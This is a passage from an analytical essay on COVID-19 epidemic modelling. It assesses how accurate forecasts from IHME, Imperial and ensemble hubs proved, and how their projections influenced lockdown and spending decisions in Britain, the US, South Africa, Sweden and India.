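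Studies that claimed to be useful described validation more often than the rest (41% against 24%) but shared their code less often (39% against 45%). The lower rate of code sharing is worrying because a government's own analysts can't rerun a model without its code.

The figures probably understate how much checking took place. Programmers test their code as they write it and often don't mention this in a paper, which may explain the very low figure for verification. The two reviewers of each study also agreed only 74% of the time on average, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The search covered only journal and conference papers in English, so it left out reports that went straight to governments, such as Report 9. Nobody knows whether modellers checked those more or less carefully.

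### Applying the CMCC's chart

A ministry choosing an imported model needs to know whether it suits the decision at hand, and a certificate cannot show this. The CMCC designed its flow chart for this purpose. Its technical group examined seven multi-country models, including those of Imperial, IHME and the CoMo Consortium. The group filled in a questionnaire about each model, interviewed the developers for up to an hour, and had them confirm the answers. Clapham, Gad and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing fitness-for-purpose and comparing the suitability of COVID-19 multi-country models*, acknowledge that they did not test the questionnaire's reliability. None of the modelling groups had published an extensive sensitivity analysis when they were interviewed.

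The chart has four stages, with questions for officials and more technical ones for their analysts:

- **Policy aims:** whether a model can answer the question at all
- **Feasibility:** whether it covers the country, and whether the ministry has the time and expertise to use it
- **Implementation:** which local data it needs, and whether anyone has calibrated and validated it for the country
- **Reporting:** whether the modellers will publish their methods and code for outside review

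The CMCC did not rank the models, because a model's suitability depends on the question it is used to answer. Its tables can be applied to a hypothetical low-income country that, in August 2020, is considering squire, Imperial's model for poorer countries, both to plan oxygen supplies and to decide whether to close schools.

| Stage | Planning oxygen supplies | Closing schools |
|---|---|---|
| Policy aims | Suitable: the only one of the seven that estimates oxygen needs | Unsuitable: it has no setting for school closures |
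| Feasibility | It covers over 130 countries and has a web application | Somebody would have to change the code |
| Implementation | Imperial fits it to local deaths, but severity comes from China and Britain | It would also need local data on children's contacts |
| Reporting | Open code and published papers, but no uncertainty range in the online tool | The same |

For schools, the ministry can stop at the first stage. For oxygen, squire is a reasonable choice if it passes one more test. Imperial fitted it only to deaths, so the ministry could test it on hospital admissions by comparing its estimate for last month with hospital records. This would take an analyst perhaps a few days and would be a real validation, at least for the hospitals with good records.

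IHME's hybrid model had a setting for school closures but would not be a good substitute. It treated people of all ages as equally likely to pass on the virus, so it could not represent children and grandparents separately. It estimated the effect of closing schools from a regression across many countries and applied the result to each of them. The CMCC warned that the transmission rates in a country's projection could therefore differ significantly from those IHME had inferred from that country's past. It advised governments to check how well the regression fitted their data.

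### Why validation does not transfer between countries

A program that calculates correctly in one country will do so in another, so countries that import a model's code can also use the results of its verification. Validation tests the equations together with the inputs and data of one place, so a model validated in one country may not be valid in another. A model's match with British hospital admissions reflects British contact patterns, compliance and hospitals as well as the virus. Two of CovidSim's three most influential inputs concerned distancing and isolation, and people who share dormitories or live in refugee camps may be unable to do either.

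A model can fit local deaths closely and still be seriously wrong. In a hypothetical city of two million people with 1,000 recorded deaths and a true infection fatality ratio of 0.25%, a model fitted to those deaths would estimate 400,000 infections, or 20% of the population. That estimate is correct if the city registers every death. If it registers only half, there were really 2,000 deaths and 800,000 infections, so 40% of people have already had the virus. The modelled curve matches the recorded deaths equally well in both cases.

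The mistake shows up only when the city lifts its restrictions. With an R0 of 2.5 and lasting immunity, the model projects that each case will infect 2.0 others, because it treats 80% of people as still susceptible. Each case would actually infect 1.5. The city would prepare for a much faster second wave than the one it gets, even though the same model had worked well in a country with complete death records.

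## How accurate the projections proved

Researchers have learned more about the accuracy of models such as IHME's, which predicted deaths over the following days and weeks, than about the accuracy of Imperial's global scenarios. Scenarios are harder to check because the conditions they assume rarely come true.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest score is the absolute percentage error:

absolute percentage error = |actual − forecast| / actual × 100%

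*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder 2021) compares IHME's early April 2020 projection of about 60,000 American deaths by the end of May with the 107,000 that had occurred by then. The error is 47,000 divided by 107,000, or 44%. This measure can give larger errors for forecasts that are too high, because a forecast that is too low can never be more than 100% wrong. It also exaggerates errors in small numbers. A forecast of six deaths where two occur is 200% wrong, but the difference would not have changed any hospital's plans.

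Most forecasters also give a prediction interval. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time, and the share of outcomes it really contains is its coverage. Picard and Osthus (2022), in *Forecast Intervals for Infectious Disease Models*, measure the shortfall with an overconfidence factor:

overconfidence factor = (1 − actual coverage) / (1 − stated coverage)

A factor of 1 means the forecaster judged the uncertainty correctly. If deaths in 35 of the 50 American states (70%) fall outside their 95% intervals, when two or three would be normal, the factor is 0.70/0.05 = 14. IHME's first intervals had a factor of about this size.

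### IHME's first American forecasts

In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared the IHME model's forecasts of daily deaths in each state with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded, without examining its assumptions. In their revised paper of May 2020, they reported that recorded deaths fell outside the first model's 95% intervals in 51% to 76% of states, even though IHME had made these forecasts only one day ahead. The table gives their one-day-ahead results for seven dates and the overconfidence factor calculated from them.

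| Forecast for | States within the interval | States with fewer deaths | States with more deaths | Overconfidence factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% | 14.6 |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% | 13.4 |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% | 15.2 |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% | 10.2 |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% | 5.2 |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% | 11.0 |

The improvement in April came from wider intervals, since the central forecasts got no better. When IHME narrowed the intervals again in early May, coverage fell sharply. Fresh data didn't seem to help the first model much. For 1 April, the intervals forecast three days before contained the actual figure in 43% of states, and those forecast the day before contained it in 24%.

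Some of the misses were due to unreliable death counts. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared five sources of daily deaths in New York State and found that they differed substantially. One had a negative number of deaths on 19 April, after a correction. Many states also report fewer deaths at weekends, which may be why the forecasts were mostly too high on Monday 30 March and mostly too low the next day. But the forecasts were of reported deaths, so their intervals should have been wide enough to allow for erratic reporting.

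Other models also did badly in New York. Chin and colleagues tested IHME's model and three others on the state's first wave, and only 10.2% of the four models' predictions came within 10% of the counts the modellers had used as training data.

IHME's forecasts of intensive care use were even worse. In the last week of March, it forecast how many intensive care beds New York would be using on 1 April. The actual number was below the forecast intervals, which were roughly 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, because the model predicted far too many patients. From the third week of April it predicted too few, and late that month it forecast that the state would be using no intensive care beds by mid-May.

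### Why the bell curve failed

IHME based its first model on how deaths had risen and fallen in places the virus reached earlier, especially in China and Italy, and used it to estimate how far along the same curve each American state was. Those places had locked down strictly. Most American states had looser restrictions, and deaths there fell more slowly.

The shape of the curve made this error hard to spot. A bell curve is symmetrical, so the projected total is always twice the number of deaths up to the peak. For an imaginary state with 5,000 deaths by its peak, the model projects 10,000 in all. If the decline takes twice as long as the rise, another 10,000 people die after the peak and the total is 15,000. The curve fits the data perfectly up to the peak in both cases, so a good fit at that point doesn't show whether the projected total is right. A bell curve also drops to almost nothing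 soon after its peak, which probably explains the forecast of empty intensive care units in New York.

The intervals were so narrow because the textbook formulas allow for uncertainty about the height and date of the peak, but not for the possibility that deaths don't follow a bell curve. Picard and Osthus point out that these formulas assume the modeller chose the right type of model before seeing the data. During an epidemic, however, modellers choose a model, see how it fits, and change it.

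Overconfidence was common among other types of model too. Picard and Osthus examined 20 models whose teams regularly forecast American deaths one week ahead between June 2020 and March 2021. Overconfidence factors of 3 to 10 were typical. The models with the narrowest intervals were no more accurate than the rest, so officials could not have used the width of a model's intervals to choose between them.

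IHME replaced its bell-curve method in two steps, described in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021). On 4 May 2020, IHME began feeding the fitted curve into an SEIR model. On 29 May, it dropped the bell curve and instead fitted a flexible line to the relationship between deaths and cases, keeping the SEIR model as the second stage. Because the new model represented transmission, it could project a second wave, which a single bell curve cannot do.

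### Whether it was a forecast at all

Schroeder, a philosopher, defends the early model by arguing that people misread it. IHME's website labelled the numbers "projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". The model assumed that within seven days every state would have a stay-at-home order, closed schools, closed non-essential businesses and severe travel limits, and would keep them all until 30 May. On this reading, 60,000 deaths was a best case, and the actual total cannot refute it because the country never met those conditions. Schroeder adds that the figure was not absurd, since Germany, with about a quarter of the American population, had about 9,000 deaths in its first wave, equivalent to 36,000 in the United States.

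IHME encouraged people to read its projections as forecasts. Its website used the word "forecasting" and said the model was meant to help hospitals prepare, and a hospital needs to know how many patients will actually come. When critics attacked the model, IHME's director, Christopher Murray, replied, "We were willing to make a forecast." Schroeder acknowledges all this and discloses having previously written with Murray.

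The defence works reasonably well for the 60,000 figure but not for the next-day forecasts. People who die of COVID-19 tomorrow usually caught it weeks ago, so whether a state locks down next week has no effect on tomorrow's deaths. The defence also doesn't explain why the intensive care forecasts for New York were far too high. The state already had a stay-at-home order, and assuming too much social distancing would have made the forecasts too low.

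### Seven international models

Friedman and colleagues screened 386 forecasting models and found only seven that covered at least five countries, forecast deaths at least four weeks ahead, and had a public archive of dated forecasts. Most modelling groups had not published their old forecasts in a form that anyone could check.

The researchers, including Murray, belonged to IHME's forecasting team, and IHME's model was one of the seven they compared. In the study's first draft, from July 2020, IHME's June model had the lowest median error at four weeks, 6.4%, against 6.5% for the model by Youyang Gu, an independent forecaster. In the final version, a University of Southern California model beat IHME's at six weeks (6.9% against 9.4%, for forecasts made in October 2020). The team also published its data and code, so there is no obvious sign that they rigged the comparison.

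However, their choice of measure makes every model look more accurate, because they scored cumulative deaths, most of which had already happened when the modellers made the forecast. Suppose a country has had 10,000 deaths, a model predicts 1,000 more in the next four weeks, and 2,000 people die. The model has missed half of the new deaths, but its error on the cumulative total is 1,000 out of 12,000, or 8%. A model with an error of 6.4% can therefore be badly wrong about the month ahead, which is what hospitals have to plan for.

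Accuracy also fell quickly the further ahead the models forecast. For forecasts made in October, the median error across the models rose from 1.0% at one week ahead to 26.9% at twelve. Predictions of when deaths would peak were typically off by 20 days at six weeks ahead and 29 days at eight, and tended to be too early.

The errors varied widely by region. An interim version of the study put the median error of six-week forecasts made in June at 56% in sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in high-income countries. Imperial's model overestimated deaths the most, and its typical six-week forecast was more than three times the recorded number. Friedman and colleagues suggest that transmission models tend to overshoot because infections in them can keep growing exponentially, while in practice people become more careful and governments intervene.

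In mid-2020, imported forecasts were least accurate in the region with some of the fewest local modellers, where governments were also least able to notice the errors. Among the October forecasts, however, the worst region was Eastern Europe and Central Asia, with a six-week error of 30%, because many models missed the winter wave. Friedman and colleagues didn't test local models, so it is unclear from their study whether an African team would have done better. Such a team would have faced the same poor death records. It would also have had to predict whether a large outbreak would start at all, which is harder than projecting one already under way.

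### Report 12 and the death counts

Imperial's Report 12 gave each country a set of scenarios instead of a forecast. The table compares two of them with what happened in South Africa and Brazil. The projections are as reported in Daily Maverick's *UK death rate report highlights urgency of aggressive, drastic measures* and The Rio Times. The excess deaths are IHME estimates, as summarised by the People's Archive of Rural India.

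| | South Africa | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Projected deaths, no action | 221,000 | 1,152,000 |
| Projected deaths, social distancing | 125,000 | 627,000 |
| Recorded COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | about 91,000 | about 619,000 |
| Estimated excess deaths, 2020–21 | 302,000 | 792,000 |

The no-action projection for South Africa was more than twice the country's recorded deaths but lower than its excess deaths, even though the country locked down. Brazil's recorded deaths almost exactly match the social distancing scenario, but this is a coincidence. The projections covered about 250 days, while the death counts cover two years, including waves of new variants that nobody had foreseen in March 2020.

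A fairer comparison for South Africa uses only the first wave. In September 2020 the country's modelling consortium estimated that the wave would end with about 37,000 deaths. That lies between Report 12's projections of 15,000 deaths with early suppression and 125,000 with social distancing. This is encouraging but not very informative, because the report's scenarios ranged from 15,000 to 221,000 deaths and almost any plausible outcome would have fallen within that range.

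It is hard to say which scenario a country should be compared with, because people's actual behaviour may not have matched any of them. South Africa locked down on 26 March, at about the time of its first recorded death, and Daily Maverick thought this was closest to the early suppression scenario. But that scenario assumed a 75% cut in contacts for the whole period, and the government had announced a lockdown of 21 days. No scenario described a strict lockdown followed by a gradual reopening. Critics and defenders of the model can therefore each choose the scenario that best supports their case.

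The other obstacle is that many countries don't know how many people died. India recorded 335,004 COVID-19 deaths in 2021. In May 2025 it released its registered deaths from all causes for that year, and *India's death toll in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salvatore, Wahl and Mukherjee, 2025) used them to estimate 2.4 million excess deaths, about seven times the recorded COVID-19 toll. The paper multiplied the 2019 death rate by the 2021 population to get expected deaths, then subtracted these from the 10.2 million registered deaths. The true figure may be higher, since surveys suggest that almost 30% of deaths in those years went unregistered.

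A large undercount of deaths can make a poor projection look fairly accurate. Report 12 projected 475,000 deaths in South Asia with early suppression, close to the roughly 481,000 that India alone had recorded by the end of 2021. But IHME estimates that the region had 5.3 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, eleven times the projection.

The uncertainty is greater still in sub-Saharan Africa. Report 12 projected 298,000 deaths there with early suppression and over 2.4 million with no action. By 25 October 2020, the whole continent had recorded 41,141 deaths, according to Imperial College London's *Situation Report for COVID-19* (2020). The commentary *COVID-19 Pandemic Response and Research in Africa* describes similar projections from the UN Economic Commission for Africa as "failed predictions of doom". Recorded deaths can't show whether that description is right. Salvatore and colleagues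 cite WHO estimates that Nigeria had more than 60 excess deaths for every COVID-19 death it reported. But where a country registers few deaths, excess-death estimates also come from a statistical model, so comparing them with Report 12 means checking one model against another.

Even a complete count of excess deaths would not establish how accurate Report 12's projections were, because it would reflect two effects that the projections do not allow for. It would include people who died because hospitals were full or they were afraid to go, and lockdowns would have lowered it by preventing other deaths, such as those in road accidents.

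### Combining forecasts

In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams in a standard format and combined them into an ensemble. A European hub followed in 2021. Teams had to submit their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so they could not revise inaccurate ones afterwards without being noticed.

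The hubs' scoring method favours narrow intervals that contain the outcome. For a 95% interval, the score is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower is better. If 130 people die, an interval of 80 to 120 deaths scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440. An interval of 60 to 140 is twice as wide but scores only 80, because it contains the outcome. The weighted interval score combines the scores for several intervals with the error of the central forecast.

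*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of weekly American deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. One was a simple baseline, which assumed that next week would be like last week. Nine of the others did no better than this baseline. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, the best result of any model, and was the only model to beat it in every state and territory. It was also less overconfident than most, although its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and so missed twice as many as they should have.

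These results also independently support the claim that IHME's central forecasts had become respectable, since its later model had 21% less error than the baseline. But the model's 95% intervals contained only 59% of outcomes, so they missed about eight times as often as they should have. The later model had largely fixed the bell curve's worst problem but was still overconfident.

Whether a model came from abroad seems to have mattered little. Dean Karlen, a physicist at the University of Victoria in Canada, built one of the best single models of American deaths, with 36% less error than the baseline. The worst model, with more than three times the baseline's error, came from a team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. All the teams could use the same detailed American data. Foreign teams modelling poor countries seldom have such data.

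The ensemble is useful mainly because it avoids very poor forecasts. It produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. A model from the University of Massachusetts did almost as well overall, but nobody could have known in advance that it would.

Taking the median of several forecasts, rather than the mean, limits the effect of outliers. If five teams predict 90, 100, 105, 110 and 1,000 deaths, the mean is 281 and the median is 105. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, found that the median was 43% better than the mean for cumulative deaths, where such outliers had a large effect, but only 7% better for weekly deaths.

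The newest evaluation of the European hub, *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026), examines how many models an ensemble needs. The researchers recombined a year of forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Britain and France into ensembles of every possible size. Most of the improvement came with the first four models. Picking the models that had done best in the previous four weeks brought no clear gain, and neither did mixing different types of model. A country may therefore need only about four reasonable models, some of which could be imported, and it doesn't have to work out which is best.

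However, an ensemble cannot predict a change that none of its models predict. The American ensemble tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, and its errors were largest when officials most needed a warning. Australia's much smaller ensemble, which averaged three models, had similar trouble. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* (2026), it performed worst in the first Omicron wave, the only period when all four of its teams contributed.

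## What the projections changed in government decisions

A projection's effect on a decision is harder to establish than its accuracy. In March 2020 ministers were also receiving reports from hospitals in northern Italy, facing pressure from voters, and seeing neighbouring countries close their schools. The best evidence usually comes from comparing what a government had already decided before it received a projection with what it did afterwards.

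### Britain's first lockdown

The Imperial figures that mattered most in London were about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain with no measures and about 250,000 with the best package of temporary measures, which was close to what the government was planning. The second figure mattered more because no minister was proposing to do nothing. Report 9 published it on 16 March, but Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had reportedly both given estimates of about that size to SAGE, the government's emergency science committee, on 3 March.

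By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than officials had thought, and that merely slowing the virus risked overwhelming hospitals. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if ill, quarantine their households and keep their distance. On 23 March it ordered them to stay at home.

Report 9 appeared three days after the view inside government had begun to change. The Imperial College team had been giving results to the advisory committees for weeks, so its earlier papers may have mattered more than this famous one. Britain would probably have locked down without the report, because intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days and other British teams' models gave similar totals. Italy, Spain and France had also all locked down by 17 March.

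Even so, a projection that brought the decision forward by only a few days could have saved many lives, because infections that double every three to five days multiply between 2.6 and 5 times in a week.

### Why modellers were slow to test a lockdown

*Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, quotes John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School. He told the inquiry that the committee had been slow to study closely what a lockdown would do. Edmunds had not known whether such radical measures were politically acceptable, so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have.

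Ministers had no projection showing what a lockdown could achieve. Hallett attributes this to the government's failure to state its objectives and "red lines". That is only part of the explanation, because nobody had forbidden the work. SPI-M-O's members chose many of their own questions and brought the analyses to the committee. They guessed what ministers would accept and limited their analyses to that.

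The rules for giving advice made such guesses hard to correct. Information flowed from SAGE to the government but not back. Edmunds described the two chief advisers, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, as "scrupulous about not reporting back" what ministers had discussed. This protected the science from political influence, but James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Vallance recalled that when officials did ask for modelling, their questions were often too detailed for the available evidence, and that requests for very specific scenarios overwhelmed SPI-M-O.

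Contact between modellers and the government improved from December 2020, when the head of its Covid-19 Taskforce began attending SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings and two modellers joined the taskforce part-time.

Some modellers thought the committee was too narrow. Leon Danon of the University of Bristol told the Inquiry that people from Imperial and the London School dominated it, which made its advice less robust. Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh complained that SAGE gave ministers one agreed view and left out minority opinions. Hallett concludes that the agreed view was useful on balance, and Medley estimated that reaching it took at most two extra days. Additional members might have asked about a lockdown sooner, but they too would have had to guess at the government's aims.

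Officials also had to explain the results to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. Vallance noted in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". The argument for acting quickly depended more on doubling times than on any death toll.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". The Inquiry concluded that they should have locked down a week earlier than 23 March, and rejected the criticism that they were wrong to impose the lockdown. It estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000.

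This figure is itself a model result, from a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial on which Ferguson based his evidence. They fitted a compartmental model to English data and reran it with earlier measures. They estimated 25,600 deaths (uncertainty range 15,900 to 38,400) instead of 48,600. Even if the model's assumptions are right, earlier measures could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

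In its executive summary, the Inquiry left out this uncertainty and wrote that modelling had "established" the reduction. On 19 February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, warning that the wording could mislead the public. The regulator had also asked Ferguson what the team modelled, and learned that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, although the summary mentioned only the lockdown.

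In a hypothetical epidemic, infections double in the week before the voluntary measures, grow by 50% in the week between those measures and the lockdown, and then halve every two weeks.

| | Voluntary measures | Lockdown | Total infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March | 100 |
| What Ferguson's team modelled | 9 March | 16 March | 50 |
| What the summary described | None before the lockdown | 16 March | 62 |

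In this example, moving only the lockdown keeps about three-quarters of the benefit, or about 17,500 lives if the same proportion applies to the 23,000. The real proportion depends on how much people changed their behaviour in the week before the lockdown, which researchers still dispute.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the word "established" was "too definitive" and said the Inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics. He also pointed out that Knock's paper had not made the earlier voluntary measures clear. But he stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, because Hallett had based it on all the evidence rather than on one model.

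Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford go further than the regulator, arguing that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports their analysis. Their complaint about the wording was justified. Neither side is neutral, since Heneghan had argued against Johnson's scientific advisers in 2020 and Ferguson's evidence rested on work by the Imperial team.

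David Paton, an economist at the University of Nottingham, writes in UnHerd (2025) that he finds it incredible that one extra week of lockdown could have cut COVID-19 deaths by almost half. He cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut deaths by just over 3% on average. But an average over many countries with different rules doesn't measure the effect of timing. If infections double in a week, acting a week earlier halves the infections and deaths that follow, whether people stay at home because of the law or by choice.

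Paton also cites a comparison of countries that found no fewer excess deaths where governments had acted earlier. The comparison is directly relevant to timing, but it is weak evidence because governments that expected the worst outbreaks had the most reason to act early.

A more serious objection is that infections were already falling before 23 March. Simon Wood, a statistician, inferred this by tracing deaths back to likely dates of infection. The time from infection to death varies too much between patients for the method to date the peak precisely, but the result is plausible because people had been avoiding one another for a week. If Wood is right, the voluntary measures were enough to make infections fall. Introducing those measures earlier, as in Ferguson's scenario, would still have saved lives. Wood's result therefore undermines the claim that Britain needed a compulsory lockdown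 on 16 March much more than the claim that it should have acted sooner. The Inquiry thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

The scenario assumes that people would have changed their behaviour as much in response to measures on 9 and 16 March as they did a week later, an assumption that deserves more attention. Fewer people had died by the earlier dates, so some of the public might have taken the order less seriously. Starting earlier would very probably have saved thousands of lives in England, but the evidence can't show that it would have saved 23,000.

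### The second lockdown in England

SAGE recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September 2020. Johnson had heard the day before from sceptics including Heneghan and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, and he chose weaker restrictions. By the end of October hospitals were filling up, and the government announced a second lockdown. At the televised briefing, Vallance showed winter scenarios, one of which reached about 4,000 deaths a day.

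These were draft worst-case scenarios of what could happen if nobody took further action. Whitty told the Inquiry that the advisers had not presented them as predictions but that people often took them that way. When deaths stayed far lower, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for being wrong.

The scenario of 4,000 deaths probably had little influence on the decision, because hospital admissions alone were reason enough to act. It served mainly to persuade the public. SAGE's September recommendation of a circuit breaker could have changed the outcome. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that introducing one then, or in early October, could have shortened the second lockdown or avoided it entirely.

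### Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland

The governments of Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own health policy, but none had its own epidemic model in March 2020. All three relied heavily on SAGE, whose meetings most of them could attend only from February.

The Welsh Government took 5% of the British estimates, since Wales has about 5% of the population. By this method, half a million deaths in the UK would mean about 25,000 in Wales. This is a reasonable first guess at the total, though probably slightly low because the Welsh are older on average, but it doesn't show when Welsh hospitals would fill up. The government had so few analysts that it appealed for volunteer statisticians, and in June 2020 it funded Swansea University and others to build a Welsh model. Rob Orford, its chief scientific adviser for health, called the Welsh models "invaluable" and wished they had come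 sooner.

Scottish officials scaled down Imperial's model of the whole UK, which was close to importing a model, although from within the same state. Roger Halliday, Scotland's chief statistician, told the Hallett inquiry that the scaled model was good enough for deciding on the first lockdown and managing hospital capacity. Scaling can mislead when epidemics differ in timing. If Scotland's epidemic ran a week behind the rest of the UK's and infections doubled every four days, the scaled figure would be more than three times too high on any given day. In May the officials switched to a model that used only Scottish data.

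Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, also complained that SAGE's advice did not reflect Scottish conditions closely enough and that she could not question its members. She therefore asked for a Scottish advisory group, which began work in March. But Gregor Smith, who became Scotland's interim chief medical officer in April, attended only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020, and its members learned little about what ministers did with their advice.

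Northern Ireland was the least prepared. Its chief scientific adviser for health, Ian Young, was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March, and a local modelling group started only after he returned, at the end of March. Regular analyses for Northern Ireland began only after Young set up a second group on 27 April, five weeks into the lockdown. The most senior official in the health department suggested that the region had no modelling capacity because it "hadn't been needed prior to the pandemic".

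Northern Ireland also had the weakest case for copying British figures. Young argued at SAGE that the region was part of a separate epidemic on the island of Ireland. The Republic closed its schools on 12 March, while schools in Northern Ireland stayed open for another week, as in Britain. A local model would have given ministers evidence for choosing which neighbour to follow, though they might not have used it. Hallett found no evidence that the region's politicians asked to see SAGE's papers or those of their own advisers.

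Better models would probably not have changed the date of the first lockdown in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, because their governments were waiting for London to lead. By the autumn they had more freedom and more local advice. On 5 October advisers told the Welsh Government that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week firebreak began only on 23 October. Northern Ireland's government chose a four-week circuit breaker, although its advisers had asked for six weeks. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. All three governments had their own analysts by then, so modelling capacity can't explain why their responses differed.

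### The White House

Report 9 projected 2.2 million American deaths without control measures. The White House received it shortly before 16 March, the day President Trump announced 15 days of voluntary guidelines on staying at home and avoiding groups of more than ten. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the government's response, told reporters that a new British model had influenced the guidelines, and singled out its finding on quarantining whole households.

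Trump would probably have issued the guidelines without the model. He had declared a national emergency on 13 March, several states had already closed their schools, and the San Francisco area ordered people to stay at home the day he issued them. The model seems to have had more influence on the details, such as the household rule.

The projections may have had more influence two weeks later. On 24 March Trump said he wanted the country open by Easter, 12 April. On 29 March he instead extended the guidelines to 30 April, citing the 2.2 million deaths that might have occurred without them. Birx said her team had made its own projection from reported cases, and that IHME had separately reached the same numbers.

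The White House and IHME projections matched only loosely. IHME's first projection, from 26 March, was about 81,000 deaths, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. The White House's range was 100,000 to 240,000, so its lowest figure was above IHME's central one. The two teams also had much the same data, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

The extension is perhaps the decision in this section most likely to have depended on a model, because Trump had publicly wanted the opposite five days earlier. But he also talked about television pictures of bodies outside a hospital in Queens, near his childhood home, which offer another explanation. The extension had limited practical effect because governors decided whether to close businesses, and about 30 states already had stay-at-home orders.

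In April the projections began to support reopening instead of restrictions. IHME had lowered its estimate to about 60,000 deaths, and Trump started citing 50,000 to 60,000 as the likely toll. On 16 April the White House published reopening guidelines that removed the full social distancing IHME's estimate depended on.

### South Africa's beds and budgets

South Africa announced its lockdown on 23 March 2020, when it had 402 confirmed cases and no deaths. The news site News24 reported that week that modellers had warned the government of between 87,900 and 351,000 deaths if it responded slowly. Those figures correspond to 10% to 40% of the population catching the virus and 1.5% of those infected dying. That fatality ratio is nearly four times what the Chinese estimates imply for a population as young as South Africa's.

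The country would probably have locked down even without the projected number, although it was alarming enough to justify almost any measure. Governments across Africa locked down at about the same time, including Ghana's, which had no established modelling advice.

The national consortium's projections had a clearer effect on spending. The lockdown had already happened, and the health department and the treasury needed to know how many beds, staff and oxygen supplies to pay for. The consortium's members worked with both. Without a model, officials would have had to make up these quantities or take them from Report 12.

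The May projection of intensive care beds needed was more than ten times too high. The error did less harm than its size suggests, because South Africa could not have staffed nearly that many beds and the consortium revised its figures as hospital data came in. But the money and attention that went into preparing for the peak were not available for tuberculosis or HIV clinics.

Panda, a group of critics led by actuaries and other professionals, calculated in May 2020 that the lockdown would take 29 times as much life as it saved, mainly through poverty. The group correctly noted that the consortium's model left out poverty. However, Panda's ratio could be that high only if COVID-19 killed relatively few people, and South Africa went on to have an estimated 302,000 excess deaths in two years. The calculation also depended on a long chain of assumptions about how lost income shortens lives,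 and there was even less data to support these than the consortium had for the virus.

### The projections Sweden did not follow

In April 2020 a group at Uppsala University modelled Sweden's epidemic with an individual-based simulation of the kind Imperial used. They projected that under the country's existing policy, about 96,000 people would die by 1 July, with a range of 52,000 to 183,000, and that demand for intensive care would be more than 40 times normal capacity. Imperial's own global projections were similar. Report 12 projected that about 0.8% of the population of Europe and Central Asia would die if nobody took action, a share equal to roughly 80,000 people in Sweden.

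Sweden's public health agency had its own modellers and did not accept such figures. Sweden kept primary schools, shops and restaurants open, moved older pupils to remote teaching, and relied mostly on advice. The government banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to care homes. About 5,500 people had died by 1 July, a seventeenth of the Uppsala estimate and about a tenth of the low end of its range.

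The Uppsala projection deserves a harsher judgement than Report 12's no-action scenario because it was meant to describe Sweden's actual policy. Its error most likely came from underestimating voluntary caution. Swedes travelled less, worked from home and stopped visiting their grandparents without being ordered to.

UnHerd treats Sweden as evidence against the British lockdown because the country later recorded one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe. But in the first wave, up to July 2020, Sweden had roughly ten times as many deaths per person as Norway, which had locked down. Sweden's official pandemic commission concluded in 2022 that the country had been broadly right to rely on voluntary measures but should have taken stronger action early.

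The agency was therefore right to reject the projection of 96,000 deaths, but that does not make all of its decisions right. That projection was easy to dismiss, and one of 10,000 deaths would have been a much better argument for protecting care homes.

### India's two mistakes about timing

In March 2020, scientists at the Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's main medical research body, published a model of airport screening and quarantine for people with symptoms. Quarantining half of those with symptoms within three days reduced total infections by 62% in the optimistic scenario and by only 2% in the pessimistic one. The model was a poor basis for a decision either way. As in Britain, the modelling left out the policy that mattered most, a national lockdown, but the Indian government announced one on 24 March, with four hours' notice, without waiting for it to be modelled.

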